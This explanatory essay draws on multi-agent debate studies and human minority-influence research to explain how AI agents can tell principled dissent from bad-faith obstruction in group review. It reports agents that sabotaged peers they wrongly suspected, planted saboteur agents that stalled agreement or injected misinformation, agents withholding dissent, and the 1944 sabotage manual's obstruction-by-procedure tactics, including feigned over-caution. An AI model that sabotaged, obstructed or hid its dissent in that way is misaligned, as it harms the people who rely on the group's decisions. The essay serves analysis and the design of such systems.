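# How an AI agent should tell principled dissent from bad-faith obstruction in group deliberation

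## What is at stake when one agent keeps disagreeing?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans, uses tools and acts toward a goal, reading the result of each step before taking the next. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that work in a shared setting and write to one another. Developers build these systems for much the same reasons that people form committees. One member may catch what another missed, and members who know different things can pool their knowledge. In group deliberation, several agents exchange reasons over one or more rounds before settling a question together. If one agent still objects when the others want to finish, they have to decide how much weight to give the objection.

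Software teams already give agents work of this kind. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of 377 surveyed engineers and engineering leaders said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic does this. Agents search a proposed change for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and a finding that stays open blocks the change.

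### How a debate runs and how it ends

Much of the research concerns multi-agent debate, a procedure in which language models revise their answers after reading one another's answers and reasons. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) set out one of the first versions in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each agent, usually a copy of the same model, first solves the problem alone. The program running the debate then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. It can repeat this step for as many rounds as the designer likes.

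One of their problems concerns a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In the first round, one agent made mistakes in its algebra and answered 225 gems. The other counted 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and answered 595. After reading this, the first agent accepted the figure for rubies but miscounted the emeralds and changed its answer to 560. The second kept its answer of 595. A round later the first agent also answered 595, writing that it had reviewed the other solutions and agreed. Nobody could tell from this message whether it had redone the sum or simply followed its peer.

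Du and colleagues found that three agents debating for two rounds reached 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic problems with six two-digit numbers, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. But they also found the agents rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. Those models were from 2023, but *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still lists withheld dissent among the behaviors that recur in groups of language models.

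A debate also needs a rule for reaching a decision. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 151 debate designs. The group itself decides in 52.3% of them, and a judge, a separate agent that reads the exchange, decides in 39.1%. A few designs try for agreement first and use a judge only when that fails. Among the 97 designs with a formal method for picking the answer, the most common methods are majority vote (46.4%) and consensus (20.6%), in which the agents keep talking until they all agree, usually with a cap on the number of rounds.

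The rule for ending a deliberation determines how much power a lone dissenter has. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, distinguish three levels of consensus: more than 50% agreement, more than 66%, and unanimity. If one agent in five objects, agreement is 80%, which meets the first two thresholds but not the third. The majority can therefore outvote the objector without answering the objection under either of the first two rules, but a unanimity rule gives the objector a veto. Designers often weaken this veto. In the consensus procedure that *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) uses as a baseline, three agents stop as soon as they agree. If they still differ after two rounds of revision, the majority answer wins, so a dissenter can delay the decision but not block it.

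It is unsettled whether voting or consensus produces better answers. With small Llama 3 models, Kaesberg and colleagues found that voting did better on reasoning tasks and consensus on knowledge tasks. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that the better rule depended on model size. Larger models generally did better under consensus and smaller ones under voting, because small models that had to agree tended to adopt whichever line of reasoning came first or dominated.

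### Five reviewers and one objection

Suppose five agents are reviewing a software release that includes a data migration, a script that moves customer records from an old database to a new one. Four want to ship, but the fifth objects in every round that the migration can lose records. The other four see only its messages, not its instructions or private reasoning.

In version A, the fifth agent brings a failing test that runs the migration on a copy of the database while a customer is editing an entry. When the migration ends, one record is missing. The agent says it will drop its objection if someone changes the script so that the test passes, or shows that customers cannot edit anything during the migration. This is principled dissent, which means disagreement that an agent sincerely holds, supports with reasons, and would drop if someone answered those reasons. The dissent can be principled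 even if it is wrong, for example because the test contains a mistake, so long as the agent would withdraw the objection on learning that.

In version B, the fifth agent worries that a power cut halfway through would destroy records. A peer has already answered that the script deletes nothing from the old database until it has finished copying and checked the copy. The fifth agent doesn't dispute this, but in the next round it repeats that a power cut could destroy records. This is stubborn dissent, which is sincere disagreement that doesn't respond to answers already given.

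In version C, somebody has given the fifth agent a second task, to keep the old database in service until the end of the month, which conflicts with the release. The agent first raises the power cut as an objection. When a peer answers it, the agent raises the backup schedule, then the names of the new columns, then the lack of a rehearsal. Bad-faith obstruction means objecting in order to delay, block or mislead the group, whatever the merits of the objection.

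That last condition is easy to overlook, but an obstructor can be right. The backup schedule may really be inadequate, and the agent in version C may have found a real fault while looking for an excuse. Whether the objection is sound is a separate question from whether the objector is sincere, and the safety of customers' records depends on the first. The definitions depend on what the fifth agent believes and wants, which the other four cannot see. After one round, they may have seen the same message in all three versions, a warning that records could go missing. Later rounds help somewhat, but an honest reviewer may also find a second fault after someone fixes the first.

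An agent that meets steady opposition can be right that the other side will not give way but wrong to assume malice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model had to move the same program to three different programming languages, each at first unaware of the others. Every agent was carrying out its instructions, but all the models in the experiment quickly assumed that their peers were impeding them on purpose and began to sabotage one another.

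### Four responses and what they cost

Both sides have to choose what to do next. To *yield* is to accept the other side's position, as when the four hold the release or the fifth drops its objection. To *persist* is to keep acting on or arguing for one's own position, as when the four ship anyway or the fifth objects again. To *escalate* is to pass the unresolved disagreement, with the reasons for it, to a person or body with authority to settle it, such as the engineer responsible for the database. To *exclude* is to remove a peer from the discussion or give its contributions no weight. A lone dissenter can yield, persist or escalate, but it can rarely exclude four colleagues.

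Any of these can be the wrong move. If the four persist in version A, customers lose data. If they yield in version C, the release waits for no good reason, and the obstructor learns that objecting works. The harm from the dissenter's mistakes is harder to see. If the fifth agent yields in version A, the group loses its only knowledge of the fault, and anyone who checks later will find that all five reviewers agreed. If it persists in version B, it uses up rounds and gives its peers a reason to skim its messages, even though the next one may matter.

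Escalation takes human attention, which software teams are already short of, though it may seem safe because it leaves the decision to somebody with the authority to make it. In the survey that Kerner reports, 45% of respondents named code review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in software delivery. The team that Wang describes wants most changes to go through with at most one person involved. A group that calls an engineer over every repeated worry works against that goal, and an engineer who gets many such calls will start approving them without reading them.

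Wrongly excluding an agent is harder to undo than the other mistakes. The group loses the agent's current objection and whatever the agent would have noticed later. It also loses the member most likely to point out that the exclusion was a mistake.

### Silencing the honest, indulging the obstructor

The four reviewers can go wrong in two main ways. They can silence an honest dissenter, or they can indulge an obstructor.

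An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much harm the first error can do. It used hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts all members share favor a wrong option and facts held by single members reveal the right one. Groups of four copies of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent holding all the facts came close to 100%. Silencing doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap, since some agents may never have mentioned what they alone knew. Agreement at the end is poor evidence that the discussion preserved the relevant facts. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that discussion erased up to 72% of the facts critical to an issue while the agents' positions converged.

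Indulging an obstructor mostly threatens the group's liveness, its ability to reach a decision at all. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a single number and planted saboteurs told to prevent agreement. Groups usually failed by running out of time, and rarely by settling on a corrupted value. These were small models playing a game in which no answer was better than another, so the result may understate what a saboteur can do when the answer matters. Wan and colleagues found that one malicious agent could slip misinformation into a discussion.

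The group can't easily guard against both errors at once, because it must act on messages, and honest and dishonest agents can send similar ones. Suppose the four reviewers stop listening to anyone who has objected for three rounds, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that 30 of every 100 honest dissenters need longer than that to build a convincing test. The rule limits every obstructor to three rounds but silences those 30 honest agents. A limit of six rounds might silence only 10, but it would give each obstructor twice as long.

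General suspicion does similar harm. When Berdoz and colleagues warned agents that saboteurs might be present, groups of the larger model reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs, against 75.4% without the warning, though there were no saboteurs in either case. Anthropic likewise concludes from its tests of gullibility and of hidden profiles that simply making agents more trusting or more skeptical cannot fix both problems, because a change that fixes one makes the other worse.

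Better evidence can lower both errors, as one commercial product roughly illustrates. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service in which several AI reviewers examine the same code independently. The cheapest tier filters their findings by vote, so it can discard a bug that only one reviewer spots. The middle tier adds another reviewer that checks the findings and can open files outside the proposed change. In one example, a reviewer warned that the app might crash if it looked for a product that did not exist. Code elsewhere in the project already handled that case, which gave the system grounds to drop the warning.

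In GitHub's tests, the middle tier caught an estimated 61% of issues, compared with 57% for the voting tier, and 75% of its comments pointed to real issues, the highest share of any tier. Its median cost per review was $1.18, compared with $0.19 for the voting tier. The tiers also differ in other ways, so the checking reviewer may not account for all of the improvement. No reviewer in this system has a motive to obstruct, so the results apply better to versions A and B than to version C.

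### How a group of agents differs from a committee

Human committees face the same two errors, but they have resources that most groups of agents lack, including variety. According to Motger and colleagues, 81.5% of debate designs run all the agents on one underlying model, and copies of a model share its mistakes. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model each infer what a teammate was doing. The error rate was 32% for a weaker model and 11% for a stronger one, but the chance that all three copies were wrong together fell only from 16% to 9%. Mixing models helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

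If the five reviewers are copies, four votes to ship may be worth little more than one. The fifth agent's dissent is also more interesting, because copies differ mainly in what they have read and in their tools and instructions. The others have reason to ask what the fifth has seen that they have not.

Agents also differ from people in what they remember. In 94.7% of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed, agents can draw only on the current debate, and 2.7% carry anything over from earlier ones. People on a standing committee know who raised three false alarms last year and who caught the fault that others missed. Without such a record, a group reviewing a new release can't discount the obstructor in version C for its past conduct or give the honest agent in version A more of a hearing for its past successes.

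Most agents also have, in Anthropic's phrase, "no reputation to lose". A person who objects at the sixth meeting in a row gives up goodwill and probably an evening, so her colleagues can take her persistence as some sign that she means it. An agent that keeps objecting uses only a little computing time, so its peers can learn much less from its persistence.

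## How do dissenting minorities influence human groups?

People who keep objecting lose goodwill, and since the 1950s social psychologists have measured how much influence they gain. Most of these experiments use confederates, who pose as ordinary participants but follow the experimenter's instructions. The early studies put one real participant in a group of confederates and counted how often he gave in to the majority. Later studies made the confederates the minority and counted how often the other participants shifted toward their position.

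### Alone against a unanimous majority

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment that looked like an eye test. Seven to nine male students compared a line on one card with three lines on another and said in turn which of the three matched it in length. Only one student was a real participant, and he answered near the end. The others were confederates, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all named the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. They gave no reasons, and Asch had told them not to argue with the participant or feign surprise at his answers (*Studies of Independence and Conformity*, 1956). Any movement toward their answer was therefore conformity, which means moving to the group's answer because the group holds it, not because of its reasons.

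The 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those 12 trials, while students who wrote down their answers alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. Twenty-nine participants never went along with the majority, and six always did. Asch stressed that most of the answers were still correct.

When Asch interviewed the participants afterward, some who had yielded said they had quickly decided that they must be wrong. Others had suspected that the majority were copying the first speaker or had been fooled by an optical illusion, but named the wrong line anyway. This is withholding, which means stating the majority's answer while giving a different one in private. A few of those who resisted had come to believe that the majority was right, but kept reporting what they saw because they thought it was their duty. To an observer, they would have looked much like the participants who were sure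 of themselves.

Participants erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but a majority of fifteen had no more effect than a majority of three.

A single ally made a much larger difference. When one other person in the group answered correctly, participants made only a quarter as many errors. Asch wanted to know whether they needed an ally who agreed with them or just a break in the unanimity, so he also tried dissenters who gave wrong answers. When the dissenter chose a line closer to the correct one than the majority did, the majority's effect fell by about a third. When the dissenter's choice was further off than the majority's, errors dropped to 9%, about as low as with a truthful partner. The two conditions aren't perfectly comparable, because the majority made smaller errors when the dissenter made large ones.

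A Macmillan psychology textbook cites 1969 work by Vernon Allen and John Levine for the finding that people defy a majority more readily when one other person does, even if that person's answer is wrong. Conformity also fell when the dissenter wore thick glasses and so looked less competent. But Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, consider this work only partial support for Asch's view that broken unanimity explains the effect. His explanation seems not to hold for matters of opinion, where a fellow dissenter helps mainly by sharing the participant's view.

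Asch also tested what happens when an ally gives up. In one version, a partner answered correctly on the first six trials, and 18 of 27 participants stayed completely independent. The partner then joined the majority, and the participants' errors rose to about the level of those who had never had an ally. When the partner instead left for an appointment, errors rose less. If a dissenter gives in without being persuaded, the group can therefore lose other people's dissent too. In the software example, if one of the four reviewers privately doubts the migration, the fifth agent's objection may allow that reviewer to say so, but if the agent gives in, the reviewer may stay silent too.

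### A minority that never wavers

Asch's confederates were in the majority. The French psychologist Serge Moscovici thought that researchers had focused too much on majority pressure, which could not explain how a few people with no power ever change a society's views. He proposed that a minority's influence comes from its behavioral style, above all its consistency.

*Influence of a Consistent Minority* (Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux, 1969) tested whether a minority's consistency affects its influence on the majority. Groups of four real participants and two confederates named the colors of 36 slides, all different shades of blue. In the consistent condition, the confederates called every slide green. In the inconsistent condition, they called 24 slides green and 12 blue. Control groups consisted of six real participants.

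Real participants answered "green" 8.42% of the time with a consistent minority, or on about three of the 36 slides per person. The figure was 1.25% with an inconsistent minority and 0.25% in the control groups. The inconsistent minority gave a third fewer green answers than the consistent one but had much less influence. Even the consistent minority left more than nine in ten answers unchanged. Asch's majorities had a much larger effect, though on a different task and with more confederates.

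According to Latané and Wolf, Moscovici's explanation is that when someone keeps stating a position to her own disadvantage, others take it seriously because they infer that she is confident, committed and unwilling to compromise. Moscovici and his colleague Claude Faucheux even argued that one dissenter could be more influential than several, because several may not fully agree with one another. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who worked with Moscovici, and two colleagues added that a lone dissenter attracts more attention and runs a greater risk of rejection, so her persistence looks like stronger evidence of conviction.

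The argument depends on the dissenter having something to lose. Another Macmillan textbook describes a 1951 study by Stanley Schachter in which groups taunted, attacked and rejected a confederate who kept disagreeing, but welcomed one who disagreed at first and later came to agree. Dissenters therefore have good reason to give way even when nobody has answered their objections.

### Do minorities change minds in private?

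A follow-up test suggested that the minority in the colored-slide experiment had influenced participants more than their spoken answers showed. Moscovici and colleagues separated participants with cardboard screens and had them write down the colors of 16 discs, each shown ten times in random order. Three discs were clearly blue, three were clearly green, and the ten in between were ambiguous. Exposure to the consistent minority had shifted the point at which participants switched from writing "blue" to writing "green", and this shift affected more people than had said "green" aloud.

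Moscovici built conversion theory on results of this kind. He argued that people facing a majority compare themselves with the others and go along in public, often without changing their minds. In his account, a consistent minority leads people to examine the issue to work out why anyone would hold such a view, and their private opinion changes. They still give the same public answer because they don't want to be seen joining the minority. Asch's doubters did roughly the reverse when they named a line they knew to be wrong.

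One test of the theory used afterimages, the complementary colors people see on a white surface after staring at a colored one. Few people know which afterimage goes with which color, so they cannot easily adjust their answers to please anyone. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) showed participants blue slides alongside a confederate who called them green, and presented the confederate as part of either a majority or a minority. They predicted that only a minority would change the afterimage people reported, and more so after the confederate had left. Their main study and a replication supported the prediction.

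Latané and Wolf cite two further studies from 1980, one by Doms and Van Avermaet and one by Sorrentino, King and Leo, that did not support the claim that majorities change what people say while minorities change what they privately see. The claim is surprising because it implies that two strangers can change how blue looks to someone within an hour.

Latané and Wolf preferred to explain majorities and minorities with the same process. In their social impact theory, the pressure on a person depends on the strength of the people exerting it (their status, power or ability), their closeness in space or time, and their number, and these factors multiply. Each additional person adds less than the one before. If *N* people hold a position, their impact is

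*I* = *sN*<sup>*t*</sup>,

where *s* is the impact of one person in that situation and *t* is less than one. Studies of conformity have given values of *t* between about 0.4 and 0.5. If *t* is 0.5, four people have twice the impact of one on somebody who has not yet made up her mind. A lone dissenter against four is therefore weaker than they are, but not four times weaker. When a minority and a majority press on each other, the members of the larger side also share the pressure among them, while the dissenter takes all of hers alone.

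Latané and a colleague tested the theory by asking 1,008 people on a university campus to sign "yes" or "no" to questions about local newspapers, on sheets that already carried up to 12 signatures. A single existing signature moved 20% of those who would have given the opposite answer, and each further signature added less. In another study, participants read one-word descriptions of a stranger, some favorable and some unfavorable. The opposing descriptions seemed simply to offset each other, and the first few on either side counted most.

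The formula fits these results well, but signatures and written adjectives have no behavioral style, so the results are better evidence about the effect of numbers than of consistency. The theory also does not predict when a public change of opinion becomes a private one. And it leaves out what people argue, as Latané and Wolf acknowledge, which is a large omission for a group that is supposed to decide by exchanging reasons.

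The broadest evidence comes from a 1994 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Wendy Wood and four colleagues. It covered 97 laboratory experiments, according to *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996). The minorities in such studies are small, oppose the majority's view, and usually have no special competence or status. Their influence was weakest when people answered in public and strongest on private measures only indirectly related to what the minority had argued. Minorities had more influence when participants saw them as especially consistent.

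This supports part of conversion theory, whether or not anybody's perception of color changed. It also means that a dissenter can easily misjudge her effect, because she may have changed how some colleagues think about a related question even if she hears no one agree. But if the group votes that afternoon, it will still vote against her.

### Consistency and rigidity

Refusing to compromise can also make people stop listening. The social psychologist Gabriel Mugny distinguished how firmly a minority opposes the authority it wants to change from how it deals with the people it hopes to win over, a distinction that Moscovici's idea of consistency can obscure. A minority can refuse to bargain with the authority and still concede points to its audience. A rigid minority makes no concessions to either. Its audience then tends to attribute its position to dogmatism or its members' peculiarities,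 and to stop considering whether the position has merit.

Suppose the fifth reviewer is an agent that objects in every round, insisting that the migration must not lose records. If it would accept a lock on edits, a later start or a trial with a few customers, it is consistent about the aim and flexible about the remedy. If it demands that the team rewrite the script in one particular way and rejects every other fix without comment, it is rigid.

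Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* lists behavioral style, flexibility and identification among the main conditions for minority influence. Mugny also became interested in identification, and *The social psychology of minority influence* (Mugny and Pérez, 1991) devotes much of its account to how people sort a minority into a social category and whether they are willing to identify with it. Listeners may reject an argument because accepting it would mean identifying with a group they dislike.

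Evidence that flexibility helps includes Nemeth's 1986 work, in which a minority that refused to compromise had little effect and a more flexible one had more, according to Save My Exams' *AQA A Level Psychology*. This raises a difficulty for Moscovici's position, because a dissenter looks unsure if she compromises too early and closed to argument if she never does. The advice to be consistent is of little use unless she knows which parts of her position to keep and which to give up, and that depends on her reasons for holding them.

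### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

Organizations that worry about too much agreement sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favored option whatever she thinks of it. Developers also give language models this role. If dissent works by raising neglected arguments, an appointed critic should do as well as a sincere dissenter who makes the same case.

Nemeth tested this, and describes one of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and exchanged arguments with what appeared to be three other people, whose messages the experimenters had written in advance. Two of them favored a low award, as the participant did. Depending on the condition, the third agreed, sincerely favored a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter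 had asked them to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made their arguments in exactly the same words. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how many were the participant's own and how many paraphrased the others' messages. Sincere dissent led participants to think in more directions, while the devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more support for the view they already held.

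That experiment did not tell participants what the devil's advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions that participants came up with. The sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates, even the one who agreed with her assigned position and so was presumably sincere. Playing the role seems to have weakened her influence anyway. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending, because nothing they say can change her mind.

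Other studies have found more benefit from devil's advocates. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) examined groups of three that divided money between two options over several decisions. Groups often keep putting money into a failing course of action, but groups whose members already disagreed did this less when one member also played devil's advocate. Reviews of earlier work also found that the technique improves decisions, though part of the benefit may come from having a structured procedure. An appointed critic is probably better than none, but less useful than a member who sincerely disagrees.

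In the compensation experiment, Person B did not exist, and the "sincere" dissent was scripted just as the devil's advocacy was. People's thinking changed because they believed B was sincere. An obstructor who convinces the group that she is sincere should therefore get the same hearing as an honest dissenter with the same arguments, and an honest dissenter who seems not to mean what she says may not get that hearing.

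### Does dissent help when every dissenter is wrong?

Hidden profile tasks can show whether disagreement helps a group even when the dissenter is wrong. In these tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, the facts that all members share favor the wrong option. In their study, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when some of the decisive facts were each known to only one member.

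Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones. Each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But the researchers gave each member a sheet that listed all four good points and only two of the bad ones for each weaker candidate, and only three good points and all three bad ones for C.

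The students memorized their sheets, named their favorites and handed the sheets back. The researchers used these preferences to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed, and the groups talked until they reached a unanimous decision.

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
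| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All members had full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement thus helped even when nobody started with the right answer. A lone dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split. The videotapes suggest why. Groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 without it, and brought up 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%. While arguing over two bad candidates, they also said more about candidate C, and once the researchers accounted for how much each group discussed C, dissent had no clear effect of its own. Talking longer is probably not enough by itself, since other studies had lengthened discussions without improving decisions. Groups with dissent were also less one-sided in returning to the facts everyone already knew.

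In the groups with a member who preferred C, that member could not have proved the case from her own sheet, which showed C with as many faults as merits. But she kept the group talking about C long enough for the others to share what they knew. These groups chose C 62% of the time, well above the one-third expected if each member's preference had carried equal weight.

The benefit from mistaken dissent is less secure. The comparison between 7% and 26% rests on only 14 successful groups and barely reaches statistical significance by the usual test. Three quarters of the groups with mistaken dissenters still chose badly. Stasser and Titus looked for the same effect in 1985 and did not find it. In their study, 12% of groups succeeded when the facts favored two opposing factions, compared with 24% when the facts favored a single wrong choice. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that at most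 15 of the 57 groups in that study had the intended split of opinion, so it may not have tested the idea properly. The participants in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' own study wanted the right answer and could win a small prize for it, so none of them had a reason to waste the others' time.

A group can benefit from an objection without accepting it. The dissenters in the second row of the table were wrong, and the groups that did best rejected the dissenters' candidates along with everyone else's. But someone has to voice the objection. Mansuri and colleagues found that in groups of language models, discussion improves answers less when agents withhold their dissent.

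Agreement doesn't prove that a group discussed the matter well. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, examined 100 human groups that had worked on the Wason card task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Of the 24 groups that agreed unanimously, 13 chose the wrong cards.

### Consistency without good faith

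In the best-known demonstration that consistent minorities have influence, Moscovici told two confederates to lie by calling all 36 blue slides green. When confederates instead correctly called 12 of the slides blue, they had much less influence. If participants had treated consistency as a sign of truth or honesty, they would have put more trust in the confederates who lied every time.

The four reviewers could make the same mistake. The obstructor in version C changes its reasons but never its verdict. The stubborn agent in version B is even more consistent because it also repeats the same reason. The principled dissenter in version A is potentially the least consistent of the three because it would give way once the migration passed its test. A rule that gave more weight to whichever agent held out longest would favor the obstructor over the one reviewer that had promised to change its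 mind.

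## What distinguishes principled dissent from obstruction?

People who wonder whether a persistent objector is acting in good faith are often asking three questions at once: whether the objector is right, whether it is sincere, and whether its conduct helps the group decide. The answers can differ, and a group that treats the questions as one may reject a true objection because of who raised it, or give an agent endless time because it is clearly sincere.

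### Right, sincere and helpful

In the software review, the agent in version A is sincere and helps the group by supplying a test the others can run, even if the test turns out to be mistaken. The agent in version B is just as sincere but delays the group by repeating itself. Suppose the peer who answered its worry misread the script, which in fact deletes each old record before checking the copy. The agent in version B is then right, but it still isn't helping, because it never points the others to the line they should reread.

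Even the obstructor in version C may help the group if its complaint about the backup schedule leads someone to discover that the last backup ran nine days ago.

The four reviewers therefore have to assess an objection whatever they think motivated it. This needn't take long, because one query shows when the last backup ran. After that, they have no reason to check again unless the fifth agent raises something new.

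Motive matters more when the others can't check a claim for themselves. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) describes the mental mechanisms people use to guard against misinformation from others, and separates vigilance toward the source of a message from vigilance toward its content. A reliable source must have genuine information (competence) and intend to share it (benevolence). If the fifth agent posts its failing test, the others can judge the content, and the agent's honesty hardly matters. If it only reports that a record vanished on its own copy of the database, they have to rely on its competence and honesty. If they ask for the test, they can often judge the evidence instead of the agent's motive.

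That is usually a good trade, because motives are hard to read. According to research that Sperber and colleagues review, people are poor at detecting lies from nonverbal behavior, even with training or when the liars are three years old. Observers also tend to attribute a person's conduct to character when the situation would explain it better. Agents that exchange only text have even less evidence of each other's motives.

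An agent can be vigilant without being suspicious of everyone. Sperber and colleagues call vigilance the opposite of blind trust, and compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide partly because everyone is watching where the others are going. Vigilance can also be limited to particular claims. In their example, a woman is generally reliable about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Similarly, the fifth agent might be reliable about database faults but less so about whether the old database should stay in service. Doubting the agent only on that question is narrower than the general warning about saboteurs that made it harder for Berdoz and colleagues' agents to agree when no saboteur was present.

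### Signs in how an agent argues

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so groups infer it from what the objector does. Several behaviors are reasonable evidence of obstruction, but a group that relied on any of them would also condemn some honest agents.

One is a failure to answer replies. The philosopher Helen Longino holds that members of scientific communities should respond to criticism, and on her account dissent becomes inappropriate when dissenters ignore it. But Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), asks who is to judge whether they have ignored it. Courts face the same problem when a juror holds out. The majority may believe it has answered an objection when it has answered a different one. Suppose the fifth agent worries that some of the copied records are blank, and a peer replies that the script counts them. The agent then has good reason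 to raise the point again. An agent may also repeat itself because the reply never reached it or is no longer in the text it can read.

Another sign of obstruction is that an agent won't say what would change its mind. A commenter on *assume bad faith*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that before making an argument that takes a lot of effort, the central question is whether the other person would give in to a strong one. But some honest agents can't specify what would persuade them. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' hidden-profile experiment, the members who preferred the best candidate had fact sheets that gave him no clear advantage, and they could hardly have known which missing facts would settle the matter. An obstructor can also easily name a condition that nobody could meet, such as a year of trouble-free rehearsals. So it helps to ask whether the others could meet the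 condition with effort proportionate to the risk.

An honest agent should repeat a decisive objection if nobody has answered it, so repetition doesn't prove that an agent isn't contributing. New information doesn't prove that it is contributing either, since the obstructor in version C brings up a new topic in every round. The information has to bear on the decision, and the rest of the group can only find out whether it does by considering it.

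An objector may also hold the two sides to different standards. The fifth agent might demand a full rehearsal of the migration but no evidence that the old database will last another month. This can be reasonable if one mistake would do much more harm than the other. In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) discuss inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. They cite the philosopher Richard Rudner's point that we should want much stronger evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Similarly, a reviewer who thinks lost records could not be recovered may demand more evidence before the migration than before a delay. The double standard is more suspicious if the agent drops its strict standard in a case where the risks are similar but the standard would work against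 its own position.

Moving to a new objection whenever someone meets the last one can be a sign of obstruction, but honest reviewers do it too, because one software fault can hide another. If the migration crashes at the hundredth record, nobody can see what it does to the thousandth until someone fixes the crash. How the agent treats its old objection is more informative. An honest reviewer would normally acknowledge the fix and, if the remaining problems are minor, become less opposed to the release. An obstructor stays equally opposed however many of its objections are answered, though an honest reviewer may too if the one remaining fault is serious enough to block the release by itself.

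### Sabotage by the rulebook

Heavy use of procedure is an especially ambiguous sign. The *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944), from the United States' wartime intelligence agency, the Office of Strategic Services, taught ordinary people in enemy and occupied territory how to slow the enemy's work without getting caught. Its section on meetings recommends heavy use of procedure, but a conscientious reviewer might do everything it lists.

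| Advice to the saboteur | An honest reviewer who does the same |
|---|---|
| Insist on official channels and allow no shortcuts | Knows that a shortcut caused the last outage |
| Talk often and at length, with personal anecdotes | Describes an earlier migration that failed in a similar way |
| Refer matters to committees, as large as possible | Wants the database and security teams to check their own code |
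| Bring up irrelevant issues | Suspects that a renamed column will break the billing system |
| Haggle over precise wording | Sees that the plan says "copied" where it should say "checked" |
| Reopen decisions from the last meeting | Has a new test result that undermines the decision |
| Urge caution and warn against haste | Believes that nobody could restore the lost records |
| Question whether the group has the authority to decide | Has read a contract that requires the customer's consent |

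The resemblance is deliberate. The manual notes that bad decisions and uncooperative behavior often cause delay and obstruction even under normal conditions. It tells saboteurs to find out which faults are common in their line of work and produce more of them. It also recommends having a plausible excuse, such as over-caution. The manual doesn't measure how well its instructions worked. But if it is right about normal conditions, much of the obstructive behavior in any organization comes from people who don't mean to obstruct.

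Comparing the amount of procedure an agent demands with the stakes might help distinguish dissent from obstruction. The manual tells managers to insist on perfect work on relatively unimportant products, sending back anything with the slightest flaw, while approving other defective parts whose flaws aren't visible. Someone who saw only the rejections would think the manager was a careful inspector, and would have to see the approvals too to notice that the manager was strict in the wrong places. A single demand for another approval is therefore weak evidence about the agent that makes it. The dispute may also be about the stakes themselves, since an agent that expects the migration to destroy records will think three approvals modest, while the others think one is plenty.

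### Having something to gain

What a dissenter stands to gain is also a poor guide to whether it is acting in bad faith, although people often judge by it and the obstructor in version C does have an interest in delay. Furman, in a review of *The Fight against Doubt*, a 2018 book by the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, reports two of their counterexamples. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, had investments in the vaccine industry. Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, had investments in alternative energy. A rule against financial interests would have excluded both men, although both defended the mainstream view.

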